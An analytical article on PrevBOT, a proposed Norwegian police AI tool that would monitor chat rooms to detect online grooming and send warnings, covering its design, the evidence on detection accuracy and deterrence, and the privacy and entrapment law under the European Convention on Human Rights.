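# PrevBOT: Inger Marie Sunde and Nina Sunde's proposal for an AI police robot against online grooming

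## What PrevBOT is and how it is meant to prevent abuse

PrevBOT, short for "crime preventive robot", is a proposed police tool that would enter open chat rooms, find those where children are at risk, and help officers warn adults who approach children sexually. Nina Sunde and Inger Marie Sunde of the Norwegian Police University College proposed it in two articles in the *Nordic Journal of Studies in Policing*. In Part I, published on 14 June 2021 as *Conceptualizing an AI-based Police Robot for Preventing Online Child Sexual Exploitation*, they ask whether machine learning can infer enough about people in a chat from their writing for the tool to work. In Part II (Sunde and Sunde, 2022), published on 1 December 2022 under the same main title, they conclude that the police could use PrevBOT without breaching the rights to data protection, privacy and a fair trial. The tool had not been built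 in 2021, but the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, Datatilsynet, has since examined a research project that aims to develop it.

Nina Sunde was a police superintendent and doctoral student at the college when Part I appeared. Inger Marie Sunde works on the law of online policing. In *AI-based Law Enforcement Online* (2022), she argues that officers are less able to be present and intervene online than on the street, a gap that PrevBOT would partly fill. She also co-edited *Legal and Ethical Issues in Digital Policing* (2025), a yearbook on the relationship between police powers and fundamental rights as technology changes.

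PrevBOT concerns child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) that begins in a chat room. In the research that Sunde and Sunde review in Part I, chat rooms are the most commonly reported place for first contact between offender and child. An adult there can write to many children at once, and often does so under a false age, picture or gender. In 2019, a Norwegian court sentenced a 27-year-old man for abusing 270 children, most of them boys under 14, over two and a half years, or about two children a week.

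Grooming is the process by which an offender prepares a child for sexual abuse. The legal offence is narrower, centring on attempts to meet the child for sexual purposes, and prosecutors often find its criteria hard to satisfy. Sunde and Sunde therefore base PrevBOT on a broader, non-legal category, sexualised speech, which includes grooming, lewd talk and the exchange of sexualised images. They treat such speech as a sign of risk whether or not anyone has committed a crime, so PrevBOT will flag some people who have done nothing illegal. This is part of the reason the planned response is a warning.

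### From chat room to suspect

Officers decide which rooms PrevBOT enters. The software takes part as an ordinary user would, so the company running the chat service need not install anything or cooperate. It then applies authorship analysis, which means inferring facts about a writer, such as age, gender or identity, from the text. Each result is a probability, and the accuracy of those probabilities is a matter of its own. The procedure in Part I runs as follows:

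1. Is there sexualised speech in the room, and are both children and adults present? If the answer to both is yes, the software flags the room as a Problematic Space, which the police should watch more closely.
2. Is a known offender in the room? The software compares the participants' writing with "linguistic fingerprints", statistical profiles of how particular people write, computed from the earlier chats of convicted offenders. A match is a lead for investigators and no proof of identity.
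3. If there is no match, which conversations contain sexualised speech? Within those, is an adult talking with a child, or is an adult of a different gender from the one in the user profile? A participant who fits becomes a potential Problematic Person.

Sunde and Sunde chose that last term to avoid "predator", the usual word in the technical literature, because they think reducing people to animals offends human dignity.

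Sunde and Sunde argue that none of the three risk features (age, gender and sexualised speech) would be accurate enough alone, so the tool has to combine them. But the gender question is worded so loosely that it covers a conversation with no child in it, where two adults flirt in a room that teenagers also use and one of them has a profile of another gender. Elsewhere in Part I, they tie the flag to public rooms that are intended for minors or used mostly by minors. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, and much still depends on the judgment of the officer who reads the output.

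PrevBOT could either observe a chat room passively, recording the conversation without writing anything, or chat automatically under an invented profile, such as that of a 13-year-old girl. Whether the second method amounts to entrapment is a legal question. When its chat partner appears to be a Problematic Person, the software flags the chat and alerts the police.

The officer then decides what to do, and may send a preventive warning that the recipient has been chatting with the police and that contacting a child for sexual purposes is illegal. The message may add that the police have logged the chat and the recipient's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. It can also encourage the recipient to seek professional help and point to treatment programmes. In case the system has flagged an innocent person, the message can include a feedback link with instructions for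 filing a complaint and contact details for a complaint service within the police.

The warning as described only makes sense for someone who has chatted with PrevBOT itself. For a person the software has only observed, Part I leaves the response to "concrete circumstances". Sunde and Sunde also do not explain how a tool that takes part in a chat as an ordinary user would learn anyone's IP address, which in most chat services only the operator can see. Unless the police requested the address from the company, one of the more frightening lines in the warning would be a bluff.

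In an invented example, an officer sends PrevBOT into a Norwegian chat room where forty players of a mobile game are talking. The software records the open conversation for an hour, classifies two exchanges as sexualised and estimates that about thirty of the participants are children, which makes the room a Problematic Space. Nobody's writing resembles a fingerprint in the database. In the first exchange, both writers appear to be adults with truthful profiles, so the software flags neither. In the second, an account with the profile of a 14-year-old girl is talking to what seems to be a real 12-year-old. The software rates the account's owner as probably an adult man, which makes him a potential Problematic Person. Later the same account writes to PrevBOT, which is posing as a 13-year-old, and that chat also turns sexual. The officer gets an alert, reads the log and sends the warning.

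If the estimate is wrong and the owner is a 14-year-old girl who writes like a grown man, she can follow the link and complain. But she would have to contact the police about a sexual conversation, and many teenagers would probably just close the window. A low number of complaints would therefore be weak evidence that there were few mistakes.

### Sweetie 2.0 and AiBA

Sunde and Sunde took the robot from one earlier project, Sweetie, and the text analysis from another. The children's charity Terre des Hommes created Sweetie, a computer-animated ten-year-old Filipino girl, and used her to expose adults who pay to watch children being abused over a webcam. In Part I, Sunde and Sunde write that Sweetie identified a thousand potential offenders from 71 countries in ten weeks. They also write that Europol received the file and passed it on to national police forces, and that many arrests and convictions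 followed.

In those ten weeks, according to Terre des Hommes' *Webcam Child Sex Tourism* (2013), four human researchers, not a chatbot, posed as young Filipino girls in 19 public chat rooms, where 20,172 people solicited them for paid webcam sex. Sweetie 2.0, the automated version, came later. Terre des Hommes describes it as software that could run around the clock in several rooms at once, to deter suspects or to hand case files to the police. The 20,172 figure is good evidence of how many adults will approach a child online, but it doesn't show that a machine can hold the conversation or that the adults stopped afterwards. Part I says Sweetie 2.0 could both observe open conversations and chat automatically. PrevBOT would do both, and would also predict age and gender and search for known offenders.

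AiBA (Author input Behavioural Analysis) grew out of research at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, NTNU, and is now a company. In *Algorithms can prevent online abuse*, an article that NTNU paid to place, AiBA's inventor, Patrick Bours, explains that the system rates the risk of a chat message by message. If the rating climbs too high, a red symbol alerts the platform's moderator, who can look at the conversation and tell the child that the other person is an adult. AiBA works inside the platform with the owner's consent, and its alerts are meant for the moderator or the child. The police would use PrevBOT from outside the platform, and its message would go to the adult. AiBA analyses typing rhythm as well as choice of words, but PrevBOT would usually have no access to typing rhythm, because an ordinary participant in a chat room usually sees only finished messages.

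### The criminological argument

PrevBOT is based on situational crime prevention, which takes the offender's motivation as given and tries to change the circumstances that make the crime easy. This approach draws on two older ideas. One is that offenders weigh risk and effort against reward, which may be sexual excitement as well as money. The other, routine activity theory, holds that crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target in the absence of a capable guardian. An open chat room full of children closely fits that description, because parents may be at home but unaware of what is happening in their child's bedroom.

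Sunde and Sunde argue that PrevBOT mainly raises the offender's risk. It puts a guardian in the room and reduces the offender's anonymity, and the offender learns of this through the warning. They add that interrupting the grooming may reduce the reward, and that offenders have fewer excuses once the police obtain information about their problematic or possibly unlawful behaviour.

Sunde and Sunde acknowledge that officers could patrol chat rooms themselves. They explain what a robot would add using extension theory, the view that technology uses the causal powers of material things to extend what people can do. With PrevBOT, one officer could cover many more rooms, which would otherwise mean paying more officers. The software could also give police a new ability, if it works, by recognising a convicted offender's way of writing among thousands of strangers, which no human memory could manage.

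The same theory gives a reason for caution, since offenders have tools as well. Sunde and Sunde warn that new technology can have unforeseen effects that cancel its benefits. One such effect can be foreseen from their literature review, which finds that offenders commonly try to move a child from the open room to a private channel. PrevBOT works only in the open room, so if it makes that room feel dangerous, some offenders will presumably make the move sooner.

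### Whether a warning deters

Part I reports no trial of the warning, so support for it has to come from studies of similar measures. The authors call the evidence for personalised intervention programmes "equivocal" and justify the offer of treatment by an ethical duty to tell people who want help where to find it.

The idea of the absent guardian has experimental support. In *Parental guardianship and online sexual grooming of teenagers*, Kamar, Maimon and colleagues (2022) placed three chatbots posing as young girls in 21 popular chat rooms over two and a half months. One bot suggested that a parent was actively supervising, one that a parent was present but passive, and one that no parent was there. Adults who had begun grooming were less likely to continue if they believed a parent was around, even a passive one. These adults are about as close to PrevBOT's target population as an experiment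 can get. However, the parent in the experiment appeared to be with the child during the chat, while a police warning comes from a distance and ends only one conversation.

The closest test of a warning message is less encouraging. In *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users*, Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025) report a randomised trial on Pigg Party, a Japanese avatar chat app where about 65% of users are teenagers. For 138 days in 2022, a machine learning model identified the players most likely to break the rules on sexual contact or to be the target of such violations. About 12,800 high-risk players got a warning message and about as many did not. The message told players that their behaviour resembled that of people who had run into trouble, and reminded them not to swap contact details, arrange meetings or send pictures of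 themselves.

Among players with female avatars, Takano and colleagues found 22% fewer violations than in the control group over the first two weeks, and the effect lasted about twelve weeks. Among players with male avatars, the difference in the first two weeks was 11%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.09), and there was no consistent effect after that. A third message made no significant difference to either group.

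Since most online groomers are men, this looks bad for PrevBOT. Many of the "violators" were probably potential victims, because a child persuaded to send a picture has also broken the rules, and the researchers conclude that the likely offenders did not change their behaviour. But the message in the trial was mild. It had to suit both victims and offenders, so it accused nobody, and it did not mention the police or the criminal law. PrevBOT's warning would mention both and would go only to the suspected adult. That might make it more effective, but the trial gives no grounds for assuming so.

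Warnings to people who search for child sexual abuse material have produced stronger results. This offence is different from grooming, though some people commit both. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department register of evidence, rates such warnings "Effective" based on trials with decoy websites, where people who saw a warning were significantly less likely to try to enter. The decoys offered "barely legal" pornography or a place to upload sexual photos of women, because researchers cannot offer child sexual abuse material.

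Two much larger studies appeared in June 2026. In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when Google changed the notice above the results of such searches. The old notice mostly told people how to report material, while the new one stressed consequences and offered therapy. The team, led by Google staff, compared about 697,000 search sessions in nine countries that got the new notice with about 372,000 in five countries that had no notice before or after the change. The new notice cut the share of sessions with a repeat search by 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). Only 0.73% of sessions included a click on a link to help. The effect is small, but it is the gain over an older warning, and the gain over no warning could be larger.

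For *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) worked with Ahmia, a dark-web search engine, where more than 3 million searches triggered a warning in 140 days. The share of warnings that led to a click on a self-help programme rose from 8.73% before the campaign to 15.67% during it. Part of that rise may be due to layout, because the new page put the programme's link first. But all eight persuasive messages also did better than a neutral one on the new page, and a message about the harm to children did best. They also summarise a British study of Pornhub, where 82% of 2.8 million users who were shown a warning and a chatbot made no further search of that kind in the session. The 82% is a raw share that includes some people who would have stopped anyway.

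Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that in earlier decoy experiments, messages mentioning the police or the tracing of IP addresses made people leave at significantly higher rates than no message. This supports the kind of warning Sunde and Sunde outline for PrevBOT. On Ahmia, messages about harm to the child were the most effective at sending people towards help. Sunde and Sunde's outline does not include this theme, but it would be easy to add.

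A search, however, is a single act, while a groomer may have spent weeks on one conversation and may have several others going. Wefers, Dieseth and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Deterring Online Child Grooming*, interviewed 14 men whom the authorities had caught communicating sexually with minors. Some proposed warning messages and visible supervision of chat sites, for example by the police. One thought that almost any intervention short of arrest would probably have been enough for him if it had spelled out the consequences. Another believed that he had needed the arrest. All were speaking with hindsight, and most were still under investigation.

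Police decoys had caught most of the men in those interviews, and some used this as an excuse, saying that no child had come to harm because the "child" had never been real. Several said they had never quite believed in the people they were chatting with. This should worry anyone designing a warning from a robot. If a message reveals that the 13-year-old was the police all along, such a man learns that he is at risk of arrest, but also that he was right to doubt the child was real.

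## Whether it can be built: accuracy and training data

PrevBOT can deter groomers only if its warnings reach them, so it needs software that can tell from a few lines of chat who is writing and what is going on. In Part I, Sunde and Sunde conclude that this should be achievable "with an acceptable level of certainty" if the developers train the model properly and keep it up to date, but they don't specify what level would be acceptable. They ran no experiments of their own and rely on earlier studies, most from 2015 to 2019, that each tested only one part of the task.

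### Recognising grooming

The highest figure comes from a 2019 study by Borj and Patrick Bours, the inventor of AiBA. According to Sunde and Sunde, they tried several classification methods and detected "predatory conversations" with up to 98% accuracy. In the same year, Bendiksen trained a model on chats that Norwegian police had seized in real investigations. It was the first study of its kind in Norwegian, and its best result was 89%.

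The lower figure is probably the better guide to PrevBOT, because much of the other research uses data from Perverted-Justice. This American organisation had adult volunteers pose as children in chat rooms and published the conversations. *Detecting Relevant Information in High-Volume Chat Logs* (2023) lists several studies that rely on these logs. The suspects in them are real, but every "child" is an adult who wants to keep the conversation going until the suspect has incriminated himself. A real twelve-year-old might change the subject, get frightened or log off. Software trained on such logs may partly learn how volunteers write.

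*Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) points to earlier findings that real victims, police officers and decoys use different language in grooming chats, and criticises current models for still ignoring the difference. In *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) compared language models' ratings of grooming risk with human judgments in chats with each of these groups. The models, which they had trained further for this task, missed cases where the adult used indirect or coded language. Groomers use such language to avoid detection, so a patrol tool particularly needs to catch these cases.

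Labelling individual messages is also hard. Cook, Zilka and colleagues (2022), in *Can We Automate the Analysis of Online Child Sexual Exploitation Discourse?*, sorted 6,772 messages from offenders into eleven kinds of behaviour and trained models to do the same. The best models were consistent with the human expert but did not match the expert's standard.

PrevBOT may also miss the early stages of grooming, because it starts from sexualised speech. The literature review in Part I describes a five-stage model in which the first two stages, forming a friendship and then a relationship, normally contain no sexual topics. One study in the review found that forming a relationship was the most prominent stage. Online groomers often move fast, which makes detection easier, but a patient one could talk to a child for days without giving PrevBOT anything to flag.

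Sunde and Sunde do not consider the Perverted-Justice data sufficient for training. They want real chat logs from criminal cases, in the language of the country that will use the tool. For the Nordic region that means five versions, in Norwegian, Swedish, Danish, Finnish and Icelandic. Real logs would make the measured error rate more realistic, but they are strictly confidential and researchers rarely get them. Iceland, with fewer than half a million people, would presumably have very few. Large language models already handle many languages, so there may be less need to train each version from scratch, but each would still have to be tested on real local chats.

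Sunde and Sunde also want specialists in child abuse to help develop PrevBOT. As an example of why, they cite several text-analysis projects that tried to separate "contact-driven" offenders, who want to meet a child, from "fantasy-driven" ones, who supposedly do not. A systematic review in 2018 found that the distinction did not hold up, since many offenders were flexible about how sexual contact took place. A program that sorted people into these two groups very accurately could still lead the police to give a dangerous man low priority.

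British police are trying a more modest use of the same technology. The Police STAR Fund describes DRAGON-Spotter, a 2024/25 project by West Mercia Police and Swansea University that looks for grooming language in chat logs from seized devices. The police already have a reason to examine those devices, whereas PrevBOT would have to find suspects among strangers.

### Estimating gender and age

Part I puts the accuracy of predicting a writer's gender at 85.75% in Portuguese, 80.36% in Spanish, 74.29% in English and 68.31% in Arabic. Sunde and Sunde cite Rangel Pardo, Rosso and colleagues' *Overview of the 5th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2017* (2017), which describes a contest where teams analysed Twitter feeds. PAN is a long-running series of text forensics contests.

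These are the wrong figures. The results tables in PAN's *Author Profiling 2017* (2017) list all four as the best joint scores, for correctly identifying both the author's gender and the regional variety of the language (Mexican or Argentinian Spanish, for instance). The best scores for gender alone were 87.00% in Portuguese, 83.21% in Spanish, 82.33% in English and 80.31% in Arabic. Sunde and Sunde therefore understated the evidence for their own proposal, by about eight points in English and twelve in Arabic.

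The corrected scores would still be hard to repeat in a chat room. The contest supplied around a hundred tweets per author, far more than many chat participants will write. In *N-GrAM*, Basile, Dwyer and colleagues (2017) describe the winning program, which counted words and short sequences of letters. When they trained a simpler version on English tweets from one year and tested it on tweets from another, accuracy was 75% or 70%, depending on which year they used for training, compared with about 82% within a single year. Many of the best clues were hashtags, names in the news and television programmes, which they suspected would not carry over to other data. Norwegian chat about a mobile game would differ from the English training tweets even more than another year's tweets did.

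Misclassifying someone's gender matters because a mismatch with their profile can get them flagged. At 82% accuracy, 18 of every 100 people with honest profiles would seem to have lied about their gender.

Sunde and Sunde report that Li and colleagues (2019) predicted users' gender from real Skype chats with 72% accuracy. But that study used typing rhythm as well as text, and PrevBOT will usually have only the text.

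The evidence on adults posing as children is even thinner. Meyer (2015) separated them from real children with 100% accuracy, but on a very small data set in which all the adults were police officers. Sunde and Sunde point out that the officers may have overdone the slang, misspellings and emoticons, yet they still call the result promising. That seems generous, because the program may only have learned to recognize police officers' idea of how teenagers write. Offenders have practice at posing as teenagers, and they can now ask a language model to rewrite their messages in a teenager's style.

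Recent studies on estimating age from language report mixed results. *Aged to Perfection* (2025) reports about 64% accuracy in sorting speakers of conversational English into age groups. It found no clear boundaries between teenagers, young adults and adults, and PrevBOT most needs to tell teenagers from adults. In *Beyond Length* (2026), the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated children's ages from their utterances with an average error of only about one year. However, all the speakers were children, so the study did not test whether the model could tell children from adults.

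Text also leaves out useful information about age. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) compared models' age estimates from recordings of children aged five to ten with their estimates from transcripts of the same speech. The average estimate was higher from the transcripts, by 1.0 year for GPT-4o, 2.2 years for Gemini and 7.0 years for Nemotron. If PrevBOT also overestimated age from text, it could overlook a chat room full of children, or mistake a child for an adult and flag the child as a Problematic Person.

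Something close to that second error occurs in a small experiment with current models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six language models three short exam answers about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The test deliberately mismatched style and age, as the 17-year-old's answer was the most formal. Asked to match answers to writers, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and DeepSeek V4 23%, where guessing would give 33%. Lee then withheld the ages and asked for open estimates, which is closer to PrevBOT's task. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave an acceptable estimate for the 17-year-old (a range containing 17, or a figure within three years of it) in 6 of 18 attempts, and three models never did.

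Three texts on one topic are too few to show how often such errors happen, and exam answers differ from chat. But Lee also found that five of the six models were no more likely to be right when they stated higher confidence. DeepSeek V4, the least accurate, reported 88% confidence on average. PrevBOT outputs probabilities, so an officer who sees "88% adult" needs to know that about 88% of the people given that score are adults.

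### Recognising a known offender

The search for linguistic fingerprints has the weakest support. For short texts, Part I cites an accuracy of 76%, which Omar and Deraan (2019) got by combining vocabulary with the frequency of letter pairs. Part I also cites a study that compared chat samples of 500 to 2,500 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). A first message such as "hi, anyone from Bergen?" gives the software almost no text to compare.

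Authorship tests also tend to use a closed list of candidates that includes the true author. In a chat room, the true author usually won't be in the police database. Lee summarises a 2025 audit by Wyss and Overdorf, who removed the true author from the list and found that the software tended to pick someone from that author's demographic group. For PrevBOT, this might mean matching innocent men with convicted men of a similar age and background.

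A larger database makes false matches more likely. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different writers only once in a thousand comparisons, and the police hold a thousand fingerprints. If the errors are independent, an innocent person checked against all of them has about a 63% chance of at least one false match. These numbers are invented, but they show that unless the false-match rate is extremely low, matches could waste a lot of police time, even if the police treat them only as leads.

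### How many flags would be right

The share of PrevBOT's flags that are correct would depend on how rare offenders are among the people it screens. An accuracy of 98% therefore does not mean that 98 of every 100 flagged people would be offenders, and confusing the two matters more for PrevBOT than any single accuracy figure.

If PrevBOT screened 100,000 people, of whom 100 were offenders, and classified 98% of each group correctly, it would flag 98 offenders and 1,998 innocent people (2% of the other 99,900). Fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. If earlier filtering had left 1,000 people, still including all 100 offenders, the same software would flag 98 offenders and 18 innocent people, and about 84% of its flags would be correct. The table also shows the results for 89% accuracy, the level Bendiksen reached on Norwegian chats.

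| Accuracy for both groups | Offenders among people screened | Offenders flagged | Innocents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 100 in 100,000 | 98 | 1,998 | 4.7% |
| 98% | 100 in 1,000 | 98 | 18 | 84% |
| 89% | 100 in 100,000 | 89 | 10,989 | 0.8% |
| 89% | 100 in 1,000 | 89 | 99 | 47% |

This is a strong argument for the order of steps in Part I, where PrevBOT checks the room before it looks for individuals. Scanning every chat room in Norway for suspicious people would produce more false alarms than the police could handle. Narrowing the search to a few high-risk rooms first might keep the number manageable.

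But the example favors PrevBOT by assuming that the first filter removes 99% of innocent people without losing a single offender, and that the software stays just as accurate on the people who remain. The second assumption is unlikely to hold, because the filter has already removed the easy cases and left the hard ones, such as teenagers who flirt with each other or adults who talk about sex in a room that children also use.

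A single accuracy figure also does not show how the errors divide between offenders and innocent people. If 2 of every 100 conversations in a test set involved grooming, a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Part I does not give the proportion of grooming conversations in Borj and Bours's data, so their 98% cannot be used in the calculation as if it applied to both groups.

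Sunde and Sunde's remedy is to combine the risk features. Suppose that three tests are each right 80% of the time for offenders and innocent people alike, that their errors are independent, and that the software flags only people who test positive on all three. It would flag 0.8% of innocent people but catch only 51% of offenders. This may be a good trade-off for a tool that sends warnings, because a false accusation does new harm, while a missed groomer leaves the child no worse protected than today, provided that nobody relies on PrevBOT to keep a chat room safe.

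The officer who reads each flagged chat is a further but partial safeguard. Sunde and Sunde note that a human can recognise sexualised speech but often needs computational help to judge a writer's true age or gender. The officer can therefore catch many mistakes about what people said, but may be unable to tell when the software has misclassified a 14-year-old as a grown man.

### The sandbox project and the Tsetlin machine

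The Police University College took its plans to the regulatory sandbox of Datatilsynet, where the regulator and the developers of a new system work through its data protection problems together. Datatilsynet published the outcome on 20 March 2024. According to Datatilsynet's *The Norwegian Police University College*, the college wants to train the tool on chat logs from cases in which the courts concluded that grooming had taken place. The sandbox project set out how the college could lawfully do this research and, after a preliminary analysis, considered it ethical to begin. These conclusions are non-binding guidance on the research only, and using the finished tool on the public is a separate legal question.

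Such logs would meet Sunde and Sunde's main requirement, which is real conversations in Norwegian, but a model also needs harmless conversations to learn from, including hard cases such as sexual talk between teenagers of the same age. If the developers used only cases that ended in a finding of grooming, the model would learn a narrower category than the sexualised speech in the original design.

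The college wants to build PrevBOT on a Tsetlin machine, a machine-learning method that produces rules people can read. Ole-Christoffer Granmo of the University of Agder created it in 2018, according to *About the author*, his biography on the method's website. IAPP's *Norway's DPA to hold sandbox seminar for AI projects* (2023) reported that his university was the college's partner in the project.

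A Tsetlin machine needs each chat represented as a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a certain word occurs. It builds rules by joining some of these facts, or their opposites, with "and". An invented example is "the writer asks the other person's age *and* asks whether a parent is home *and* does not mention the game". Each possible part of each rule has a small counter, called a Tsetlin automaton, and the part is included in the rule only if the counter is in the upper half of its range.

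During training, the machine adjusts the counters as it goes through chats that people have labelled as grooming or harmless. When a rule correctly matches a grooming chat, the counters for facts that are true of that chat tend to move up, so the rule gradually describes a recurring pattern. Other counters occasionally move down, which keeps the rule from becoming too specific. When a rule wrongly matches a harmless chat, the machine raises the counters for conditions that the chat does not meet, until the rule no longer matches it. The machine learns rules for harmless chats in the same way. In a new chat, each matching rule counts as one vote for or against grooming, and the total gives the result.

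An officer or someone handling a complaint could then see which rules had matched, which is a real advantage in a tool used to accuse people. But a trained machine may contain thousands of rules, and a list of two hundred that each contributed slightly to a result would not explain much. Neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, can also be partly inspected. Science Norway's *Can a Norwegian invention revolutionise artificial intelligence?* notes that researchers can calculate what a neural network gives priority to, although its answers remain hard to interpret.

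Performance is the bigger uncertainty. Datatilsynet calls it the "pivotal question" whether functions that others have shown to work in neural networks can be transferred to a Tsetlin machine and work together there. The sandbox project's assessment was hopeful but only theoretical, because the project did not see a Tsetlin machine in operation. Coded language could be a particular problem. If the yes-or-no facts record only which words occur, it will be hard to write a rule that detects a message whose words are all innocent, and Bihani and Rayz found that even neural language models miss many of these. The college may have to choose between a tool whose mistakes can be explained and a more accurate one.

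### Where the project stands

In March 2024, PrevBOT was still a research project at the concept stage. Datatilsynet suggested that a new sandbox project could examine whether using it in practice would be lawful, but Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects*, with entries up to February 2026, includes no second report on PrevBOT. The Norwegian police do not name it in their list of research for 2025 either, though they describe the list as incomplete, and it includes a doctoral project on grooming at the Police University College. The work may be continuing, but there is no clear public evidence that anyone has trained a working PrevBOT or measured its error rate.

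On 13 March 2026 the Norwegian government proposed a bill, Prop. 36 L, with new rules that could make it easier to use police data to test and develop information systems. It is unclear whether parliament has passed the bill and whether the rules would cover research at the college. The bill's summary mentions the college, but in connection with the police certificates it may require from applicants for further training.

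## Whether the police may use it: privacy, provocation and fair trial

Even if PrevBOT were accurate, the police would be using it to record children's conversations and sometimes to pose as a child. In Part II of *Conceptualizing an AI-based Police Robot for Preventing Online Child Sexual Exploitation*, Sunde and Sunde examine privacy, police provocation, self-incrimination and data protection, and then the AI Act. They conclude that the police may lawfully implement the concept, which means that a lawful PrevBOT is possible. Many versions could still be unlawful, and Part I leaves open several details that would decide this. Case law since 2022 has moved mostly in PrevBOT's favour.

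The European Convention on Human Rights, which has the force of law in Norway, protects privacy and the right to a fair trial. Norway is not an EU member, but it follows the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection rules for police and prosecutors.

### Privacy in an open room

Anyone can enter an open chat room, so users have little ground for complaint if a stranger reads what they write there. Recording their messages raises a separate privacy question. In *P.G. and J.H. v. the United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that people in public must expect others to see them, but held that making a systematic or permanent record of them may raise private-life concerns. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a case included in the Court's factsheet *New technologies*, it found a breach of Article 8, the right to respect for private life, because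 British police kept the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted.

PrevBOT would log the conversations in a chat room and also infer things that users may have chosen to hide, such as their age. This would almost certainly interfere with their private life.

Article 8(2), reprinted in *Essentials in cybercrime*, permits interference that is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for one of several aims. These include preventing crime and protecting the rights of others. PrevBOT's aim therefore qualifies, but its basis in Norwegian law is less certain.

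Section 1 of the Police Act, which the Norwegian Police (2026) quote in their threat assessment, requires the police to promote security "through preventive, enforcing and helping activities". Lovdata's English version of the *Police Databases Act* (2010) includes preventive work among the purposes of the police. The police also invoke an unwritten power, based on custom, to take intrusive measures that are necessary and proportionate. These sources give the police a task but do not describe a method, and no one reading them would guess that the police might use a robot to pose as a 13-year-old in a chat room.

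This matters because the Convention requires more than a legal basis. The law must also be accessible and clear, let people foresee how the state will act, and limit official discretion, as Naarttijärvi (2019) explains in *Legality and Democratic Deliberation in Black Box Policing*. Nilsen (2022), a researcher in a Norwegian police district, argues in *Norwegian police law, crime prevention and its (need for more) democratic legitimacy* that Norwegian police law lacks precise rules on police powers in general and on preventive work in particular. This criticism concerns the law's democratic legitimacy, and a law can fall short of that ideal without breaching the Convention. But a clause that is adequate for an officer who looks briefly into a chat room may not be adequate for software that profiles everyone there.

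Norway's human rights institution, NIM (2026), makes the related point that the law on covert surveillance must be especially precise, so that people can understand when and on what conditions the state may watch them in secret. NIM adds that prevention necessarily relies on a judgment about what someone will do in the future. PrevBOT makes such a judgment when it treats sexualised speech as a sign of risk. The strictest standards are arguably meant for phone taps and similar measures, and need not apply when the robot only observes an open chat room, which is less private. That argument is weaker once the robot exchanges private messages under a false name.

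The AI Act cannot provide the missing legal basis because, as Inger Marie Sunde points out in *AI-based Law Enforcement Online*, it adds conditions to existing law and does not itself authorise the police to process personal data. A short Norwegian statute could settle most of this by stating which rooms the police may enter, who authorises entry and how long the police may keep the logs. Without such a statute, the legal basis seems to be the weakest part of the privacy case.

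### Is it proportionate?

Article 8 also supports the case for PrevBOT, because it obliges the state to protect children from other people. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had posted a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. Finnish law gave the police no way to make the service provider reveal who had posted it, and the Court held that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life.

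*K.U.* is good authority that online anonymity must sometimes give way. But it concerned a single past offence by one unknown culprit. It does not oblige states to patrol chat rooms, and it gives little guidance on how many bystanders the police may screen if they do.

The argument that PrevBOT is necessary has to be more practical. Children often do not report grooming, and nobody else in the room can see a private message. Less intrusive measures exist, such as having the platform moderate chats with a tool like AiBA, but they only work if the platform's owner wants to use them. The breadth of the search probably matters most. If PrevBOT scanned hundreds of rooms and most of its flags were wrong, the police would struggle to defend it as proportionate. They could defend a search of three rooms much more easily if they had a documented reason for choosing each one.

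Sunde draws a similar limit for people with convictions. Once they have served their sentences, she argues, they have the same right as anyone else to be presumed innocent and left in peace. The police must therefore establish that a room is risky before they search it for linguistic fingerprints. Part I already puts the steps in that order, apparently for practical reasons. Under her argument, the law requires that order, and an officer who ran the fingerprint search across every open room in Norway would be breaking it.

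### A robot posing as a child

The police can work undercover without violating Article 6 of the Convention, the right to a fair trial, but a state cannot convict people on evidence of crimes that its own agents brought about. Bringing about a crime in this way is entrapment, which the Court also calls incitement, and no public interest can justify using the evidence.

The Court first considers whether the police investigated in "an essentially passive manner". It examines why they mounted the operation, in particular whether they had objective grounds for suspicion, and whether they pressured the person into committing an offence he would not otherwise have committed. If the police were passive, the Court normally inquires no further. If they were not, or if the evidence is unclear, it examines how the national courts dealt with the complaint. The prosecution must prove there was no incitement,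 unless the defendant's claim is wholly improbable.

When Part II appeared, the requirement of suspicion was an obvious difficulty, because the European Court of Human Rights had generally looked for suspicion against the particular defendant, and a robot with a child's profile waits for contact from anyone. The Court's first judgment on purely online entrapment, *Helme v. Estonia* (2025), has largely removed that difficulty.

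In 2019, Estonian police had information that people were having sexual chats with children under 14 on certain websites. A prosecutor authorised an undercover operation on one of them, a chat site whose name means "hall of love", and for two months an officer used the name "Marleen12" there. Peeter Helme wrote to her on the first day. Six minutes into the chat she told him she was 12. He came back on eleven other days, started every conversation and was always the one who brought up sex. An Estonian court convicted him of attempted sexual enticement of a minor.

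Helme argued that the police had known nothing about him beforehand and had chosen the username as bait. The Court accepted that the police had not suspected him earlier but did not consider this decisive. Their suspicion was tied to "a defined and limited virtual space", and on a site where people hide behind changing nicknames, the police might not be able to identify suspects first. The Court also gave weight to the victims of such crimes being children, who may not understand what is happening or report it. The username indicated an age but did not invite sexual talk. The officer had stayed passive, so the Court found no violation.

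Judge Pavli voted with the majority "not without some hesitation". He doubted that suspicion about a place would be enough to prevent fishing expeditions and random "virtue testing", especially in places that people also use for lawful purposes. Judge Mingorance Cairat dissented. She agreed that the officer had behaved properly, but thought the police had gone in with only a general awareness that such things happened on the site. She feared that undercover methods would become a tool for general surveillance of online communications.

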